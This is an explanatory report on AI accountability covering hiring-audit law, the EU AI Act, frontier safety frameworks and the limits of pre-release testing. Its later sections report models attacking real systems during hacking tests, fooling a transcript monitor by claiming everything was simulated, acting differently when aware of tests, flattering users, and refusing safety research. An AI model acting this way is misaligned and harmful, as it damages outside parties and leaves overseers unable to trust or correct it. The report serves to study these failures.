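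The vendor reduces risk until a further reduction would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. In the worked example, everyone knows the starting risk is 0.6, and the required documentation gives the regulator an 18% chance of usable evidence. If switching vendors is so expensive that customers don't monitor, the vendor reduces the risk by 0.18, to 0.42. Doubling the documentation standard would raise the chance of usable evidence to 33% and reduce the remaining risk to 0.27. In this model, better documentation reduces harm only because the regulator can penalise the vendor for what it reveals.

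Local Law 144 lacks that link, since it penalizes missing audits and notices, not biased tools. If no other penalty existed, the vendor in the model would meet the standard and do nothing to reduce the risk. Other discrimination laws give companies a reason to fix bias, but also a reason not to publish evidence of it. The model leaves out the option of not publishing. Its vendor must meet the standard to sell anything, whereas a New York employer can decide that the law doesn't apply.

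In the model, strong independent audit rights work no matter how hard it is to switch vendors. But Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become a form of proxy compliance, because the auditor and the company may both benefit from looking rigorous. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, platforms pay for their own audits. A company can also accept the tests but resist their consequences, as Upstart did when it rejected its monitor's standard for choosing a fairer model.

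### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much more than a yearly ratio. It sets duties for *high-risk* systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and they require both plans and measurements.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Does it require measured behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
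| Quality management (Article 17) | Write policies and procedures, including for testing and monitoring | Mostly a plan |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Partly, through testing |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Achieve "appropriate levels" | Yes, but with no set number |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Write a plan, then collect and analyse data on performance in use | Yes, but the provider designs the monitoring |
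| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report them to the authorities | Only after something has gone wrong |

Article 72 comes closest to requiring a continuing behavioural check, because the provider must use data from real use to judge whether the system still complies. A provider could still write a detailed plan that measures uptime and customer complaints but not wrongful refusals. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, observe that the Act's duties depend on somebody being able to break "accuracy" down into measurable criteria, but that the Act gives little guidance on how.

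Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also have it assessed for conformity with the Act. In many cases the provider may do this itself, and it needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". *Governance-as-Code* gives the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after the assessment, staff rebuild the document collection the chatbot searches, and its hallucination rate on specialist questions rises from 4% to 9%. The underlying model has not changed, so nobody has to repeat the assessment. Continuous risk management or post-market monitoring should catch the increase, but only if the provider measures the rate again after the update.

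The high-risk duties were due to take full effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the timetable that year. The European Commission had proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, far more than a New York employer risks under Local Law 144.

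### What the paperwork made possible

Most of the evidence of weaknesses in New York's audits comes from the audits themselves. Researchers could find the random scores and missing applicants only because employers had published the reports. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from a single analysis. The Comptroller then used published audits to check the city's work. In Australia, the Royal Commission could establish what officials knew about Robodebt partly because the officials had kept the 2014 legal advice and the brief the minister signed.

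Documents also make it easier to hold someone responsible. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit even if a vendor built the tool. Earnest's policy named the officer who should have received the certificates, so Massachusetts could allege that the company had ignored its own rule.

Records also let people compare versions of a system, if somebody keeps them. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but matching 2024 reports for only 13 of them. Some new reports replaced the old ones at the same web address. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a change in the ratios came from a change in the tool.

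Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to improve hiring by making employers measure outcomes and discuss whether they need these tools. One company told the researchers it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. The law changed what that company did, but this may not have helped applicants, because the law does not require anyone to audit the people who make the decisions instead. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers whom Smart Check was meant to replace were biased too.

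### When a finding forces a change

New York's auditors often had trouble getting the data they wanted, and a fair test would also need the employer's actual cut-off score. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could let auditors run their own tests through a remote connection, without the vendor having to hand over the model.

An auditor's independence matters most when the results are bad. Local Law 144 bars auditors who have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor and can keep the report off its website. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit with the regulator before they use a tool. Having the auditor file the report directly would be safer still, because the employer couldn't withhold it.

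A yearly audit may also describe a version that the employer no longer uses. *Governance-as-Code* proposes that changes to a system automatically trigger new tests. Some changes would start a robustness test within four hours, others would also require a manual review within 48 hours, and a new capability would lead to a full reassessment. In trials on two company systems, the software reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75% less labour. Two systems are too few to show that this would work generally, and automated checks catch only the problems that somebody has specified.

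The threshold should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published tests of how often GPT-4-0314, an old OpenAI model, revealed an email address that a user had given it. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Their method grades a system on its worst result and gives the highest severity rating to any rate of 60% or more, so the 84% result gave the model the lowest grade. A company free to choose its measure afterwards could have reported the 0%, or the average of 45%. The thresholds are a first attempt, though, and the researchers' auditing company, Eticas, keeps most of its other thresholds private.

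Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio for hiring tools, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. This would attach a consequence to a bad result, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to choose favourable data or claim that the law doesn't cover them. A minimum would therefore work only if employers had less control over those choices.

Somebody also needs the power to stop the system. Local Law 144 bars employers from using a covered tool without a recent audit but lets them keep using one whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check was less independent because the city was testing its own system, but the alderman responsible had the authority to end the project and did so.

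## What frontier AI safety frameworks cover and what they leave out

New York's hiring law requires a test but doesn't make anyone act on a bad result. In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer tries to decide in advance how it will respond, by naming the dangerous abilities that would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back. Nearly all of these abilities concern catastrophes, such as a biological attack. The frameworks didn't cover two well-known failures: a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and the sexualised images of real people that xAI's chatbot Grok made on request.

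### From a named risk to a published report

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks that follow much the same chain. The table shows this chain for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Step | OpenAI's approach | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | More attacks by people who could not have made such weapons before | A judgement |
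| Capability threshold ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | A judgement |
| Evaluation | Testers measure the model's relevant abilities | Behavioural evidence |
| Safeguards | Protection against misuse before release, and security controls | A plan, plus behavioural evidence if someone tests it |
| Sign-off | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends and company leaders decide | A judgement |
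| Published report | A system card | A record of the other steps |

Even the evaluation results need interpreting, because nobody can ask novices to build a real weapon. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws, though it still calls the first document its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In the new framework, OpenAI describes its routine tests as proxies. It bases the final decision about a threshold on "holistic judgment" and treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in use.

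Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had the same difficulty. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues for claims such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also lists ways its conclusions might be wrong.

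*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why some of these claims are harder to support than others. Testers can establish that a model has an ability by watching it succeed, but they can't establish that it has no hidden objective, because a model that concealed one throughout the test would produce the same results as a model without one. A developer claiming that its model has no hidden objective therefore has to rely partly on argument, however many tests it runs.

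A numerical limit fixed in advance is not necessarily better than judgement. xAI's August 2025 framework required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of how often models lie under pressure, so a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have passed.

### How much harm counts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI closely tracks a risk of such harm only if it meets four conditions: there is a plausible path to the harm, OpenAI can measure the relevant ability, the harm is impossible with older tools, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

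OpenAI's governance framework covers much smaller disasters than the other OpenAI document, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients would therefore meet the governance framework's threshold but fall below the other document's.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the Preparedness Framework applies only to specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. Mass manipulation is an example of a risk that has moved in and out. OpenAI stopped treating it as a tracked risk in 2025, a change covered in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). It reappears in the governance framework, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

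Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI in sensitive roles, and for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist human control. Meta's framework from earlier that year covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

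Companies that name the same risk can set very different thresholds for it. For automated AI research, one of Anthropic's tests is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is likely to, plausibly because of automation. One of OpenAI's tests for its highest level, "Critical", is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9²), and a year at five times the pace is equivalent to an increase of about 59,000-fold (9⁵). OpenAI also has a lower threshold, but crossing it requires only stronger security.

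In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a doubling in the pace of progress due to AI counts towards its threshold only if overall progress accelerates. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect a runaway trend, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect one. An outsider would still find this hard to check, since nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI.

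Anthropic decided in November, based on its expectations of future models, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's decision concerns the company's rate of progress and the system card concerns a single model. But a reader who saw only the system card would have missed the more important conclusion.

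### Retesting, internal use and the power to stop

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When it reassesses risk | Every three to six months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | At each release that the framework covers |
| Models used only inside the company | Included if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Need stronger security at "High" and safeguards during development at "Critical" |
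| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| The board's part | Receives the decision, but must approve it in some cases | A committee oversees decisions |

Internal use matters because staff may give a model access to the company's code and research long before the public can use it. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed. Google DeepMind has extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight.

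Under these procedures, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that competitors' models already pose. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. They can publish their disagreements but can't block the model. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review, which will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

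In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That could be true, but under the new policy a competitor's conduct can justify a release that the old policy would have forbidden.

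Both companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might be at that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. These steps also followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Some Astra training continued in environments that met stricter security rules. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model was at the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards for release.

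OpenAI writes the standard that ends such a halt. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach beyond the framework. There is also a dispute about who carries out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

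Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Under its policy, the company would "strongly consider" such a pause, but it is required to delay only in certain competitive situations. The pause is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue without a binding promise to do so, but Anthropic can also decide when to end the pause.

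### What the laws require

Three sets of rules have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act |
| Main documents | A published framework and a report for each new frontier model | A published framework | A framework and a report on each covered model, sent to regulators |
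| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | The state Attorney General | The state Attorney General, with a new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

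Developers that sign the EU code commit to providing more evidence of how their models behave. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework based mainly on the code's safety chapter. An earlier version has sections on monitoring after release, independent outside assessors and readiness for serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in another way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

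None of these rules sets a level of measured risk above which a developer must withhold a model. California requires the company to describe its own thresholds, so two companies can both comply while using very different ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would go further, with testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

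The laws may also affect how companies write their safety documents. Anthropic puts its legal commitments in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has designated its governance framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the one California requires. Using separate documents is a reasonable way to handle laws with different definitions, but it may also mean that a company can break a promise in its more ambitious document without breaking the law.

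### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, agreed with users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of behaviour. OpenAI had also run an *A/B test*, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests used to approve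 a release measured it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the model's flattery. It measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was prone to the same bias. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that previously kept flattery in check.

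This pass was close to accurate. OpenAI had checked how the model behaved, partly on real users, and nothing suggests that it misreported the results. It measured approval but also needed to measure honesty. It would probably have found the problem by comparing the new and old versions' answers in a few hundred test conversations where users proposed foolish plans.

The Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the update even if everyone had followed it perfectly. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy, and sycophancy could plausibly lead to serious harm for some users. But the harm was far below thousands of deaths, was not immediate for most people, and could be remedied.

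OpenAI promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some updates early. With these changes, someone had to explicitly approve a model's everyday behaviour, which had not been required before.

### Grok's posts and images

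Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software and instructions around the model, not the model itself. Grok had been instructed not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, and it replied to extremists in their own tone.

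At the time, xAI had only a draft framework, written for future models. The final version came out the next month and covered loss of control and malicious use, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Neither version would have required anyone to check for hateful posts after a change to Grok's instructions. Staff could easily have done a shadow run, generating replies to a few hundred real posts and reading them before Grok published any. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland's government said it would report the company to the European Commission.

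The second failure did more direct harm. Around the start of 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted images of real women, and some children, in bikinis or transparent clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group behind the TikTok test accounts, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is not a count of victims, because some of the images of adults may have shown people who consented or did not exist.

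xAI already had a rule against much of this. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. But Grok carried out many of the requests anyway, and at first xAI responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after that announcement, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they said that the person had not consented.

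Regulators acted under laws on online content rather than laws on frontier AI. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. California's Attorney General, who also enforces SB 53, ordered xAI to stop producing sexual images of people without their consent.

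### Whether other policies cover everyday harm

Developers can reply that their frameworks are meant for catastrophes and that other policies cover these failures. Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI says that it addresses many lesser harms elsewhere, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention. This is a sensible reason to keep the frameworks narrow, because senior staff who had to review every minor complaint would have less time for risks such as biological weapons.

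A usage policy mainly tells customers what they may not do. It doesn't commit the company to measure how often its product helps them do those things, or to withdraw the product if that happens too often. xAI had a suitable rule but no effective control to enforce it, while OpenAI had controls but didn't have a test for the fault that mattered. Neither company had published a limit for the harm in question of the kind it would publish for a catastrophic risk it tracks.

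Developers could apply that part of the frameworks to everyday harms without adding those harms to the frameworks. For instance, xAI could have published a limit on how often Grok could fulfil test requests to undress a real person, tested each update against that limit, and named someone to stop any release that failed.

### Disputes over whether companies follow their own documents

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Burnat and Davidson cite the study as evidence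 that partial compliance is widespread and that companies report through marketing. A low score can also mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, which is especially likely for security.

Anthropic has published some of its own lapses, which few companies do. In 2024 it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The lapses were small, and Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal. It began to track the missing techniques, but dealt with the lateness by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. Anthropic therefore decided for itself both how serious its missed deadline was and what the new deadline should be.

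The first major dispute under SB 53 was over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. For such models, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not put these in place and had broken the law by departing from its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that it had no evidence that this model did. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

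Both readings have some support in the text. The list of safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. But the risk description beside it refers to models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which favours OpenAI. OpenAI's case is weaker in practice, because on its reading, whether the safeguards were required depended on an ability for which the company had no settled test. The framework lists long-range autonomy among the abilities that need more research, partly because some of them can't yet be measured rigorously.

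The dispute also suggests that making companies follow their own documents could discourage them from writing precise promises, which critics can enforce more easily than a promise to use judgement. In the governance framework that OpenAI published three months later, most of the risk levels for loss of control "remain exploratory". OpenAI had other reasons to write that document, including the EU code, and there is no evidence that the complaint influenced it.

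Regulators can also use older laws that don't depend on a company's framework. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas could let the commission compare the companies' public statements with their internal records of what their models did, but they are not findings that either company broke the law.

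## How well tests of frontier models predict their behaviour in use

Suppose a model fails badly in one of every 10,000 conversations. A developer who tries 5,000 typical prompts before release has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures. If people then have 10 million conversations a day with the model, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. The developer could accurately report in a system card that it saw no failures in testing. But by the 3/*n* rule, this result would give 95% confidence only that the model will fail fewer than 6,000 times a day. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

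### Estimating rare failures

Running more prompts is easier than checking the answers. Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain a failure, and an automated grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good answers. It would flag about 1,000 good answers along with the 100 failures, and people would have to read all 1,100 to tell them apart.

Developers can also use a small test to forecast failures in wider use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful response, including probabilities too small to show up in a few tries. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so the researchers could extrapolate to many more users. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes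 that the public will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers.

That assumption is shakier for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, because researchers have to imitate an agent's whole working environment to test it realistically. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe such a test for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They had four leading models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company, to see whether any would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of its Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so this result is weaker evidence for those two models.

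### When a model recognises a test

Unlike Amsterdam's Smart Check, a language model can detect that a scenario looks artificial, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and act differently. This is a particular problem for alignment tests. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that these tests must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not just whether it can.

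Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at detecting when it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the later Mythos Preview appeared more aware of being tested than Opus 4.6.

Researchers detect much of a model's awareness of being tested by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but they probably miss some. In a simulated hacking exercise that AISI ran in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question may have prompted some of those answers.

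There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test than when they were not, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

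A model may behave better in testing than in real use because it recognises an alignment test, or worse because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and assumes that nobody can get hurt.

### Models that left their tests in 2026

In 2026, several models broke into real systems during *capture-the-flag* exercises, which test hacking ability by having a model get into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. In July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents. In August it found a fourth, among runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported that it had found no other incident as serious.

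Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the exercises, which an outside company had built, left the internet accessible. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were turned off, as is standard in these tests.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. An internal research model got into an unrelated system but stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own practice target and tried eight times to end the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into a third party's system.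 Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide its actions or had a goal beyond the exercise.

In the British incident, UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had not told the models to avoid using it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody came to harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment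 failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misconduct this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

An earlier decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic had trained two versions, and only one practised on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now considers the choice a mistake. OpenAI made a similar trade-off when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o.

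### How one model can have two very different failure rates

At least six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or about one in 23,500, went wrong in this way. A tester who drew 5,000 of those runs at random would have had about an 81% chance of missing all six. But when Anthropic later simulated an impossible exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

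Both figures can be right because they measure different things. If *s* is the share of tasks that put a model in a dangerous situation and *r* is how often it misbehaves there, the share of all tasks that end in such a failure is *s* × *r*. Anthropic's simulation estimates *r*. A model with an *r* of 82% would cause 82 incidents in 10 million tasks if one task in 100,000 created the situation, and 8,200 if one in 1,000 did.

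Anthropic does not know how often the conditions arise in real use. Its 82% figure may also be too high, because the automated tester that ran the simulation was trying to bring out bad behaviour. A developer needs records of real use to estimate *s*, and a targeted test to estimate *r* when the situation is rare.

### Telling the model that the target was real

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In its first report, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

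AISI tested the explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers went back to the point in the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary of its work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then had the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In separate runs, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful and whether it was allowed.

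After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, which would have reassured a tester who had only asked about it. But even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Most of the other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

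Anthropic's own replays of the software package incident were slightly more encouraging. Mythos 5 ignored moderately strong signs that it was on the real internet, but stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. For Opus 4.7, which already knew that its target was a real company, what mattered was permission:

| What Anthropic added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
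|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. For this model, a clear statement of what was off limits might have prevented the incident.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 showed a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete its tasks. Its invalid justifications all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more of them than any other model they compared. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers lacked information about Anthropic's training, so their evidence on the cause is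 indirect.

Such reasoning can also defeat monitoring. Anthropic tested a system in which another model reviews an agent's records afterwards. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software package incident, apparently because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the actions, the system flagged about 50%. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that can stop a run in progress, and these reliably caught the same behaviour.

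### Why newer models' results are hard to read

Newer Claude models do better in simulations of these incidents, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. AISI ran models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, whereas Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving someone.

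| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 looked almost safe in AISI's test but misbehaved in nearly a third of runs in Anthropic's.

In Anthropic's runs, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying they were in a simulation, so the runs may overstate the harm they would do on the real internet. In AISI's test, the newer Anthropic models suspected they were being tested for alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did, so their low rates of misaligned behaviour may make them look safer than they are. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the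 test.

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of simulated runs, testers will measure an attack rate of 3%. If it almost never suspects a test in real use, its attack rate in similar situations will be close to 30%.

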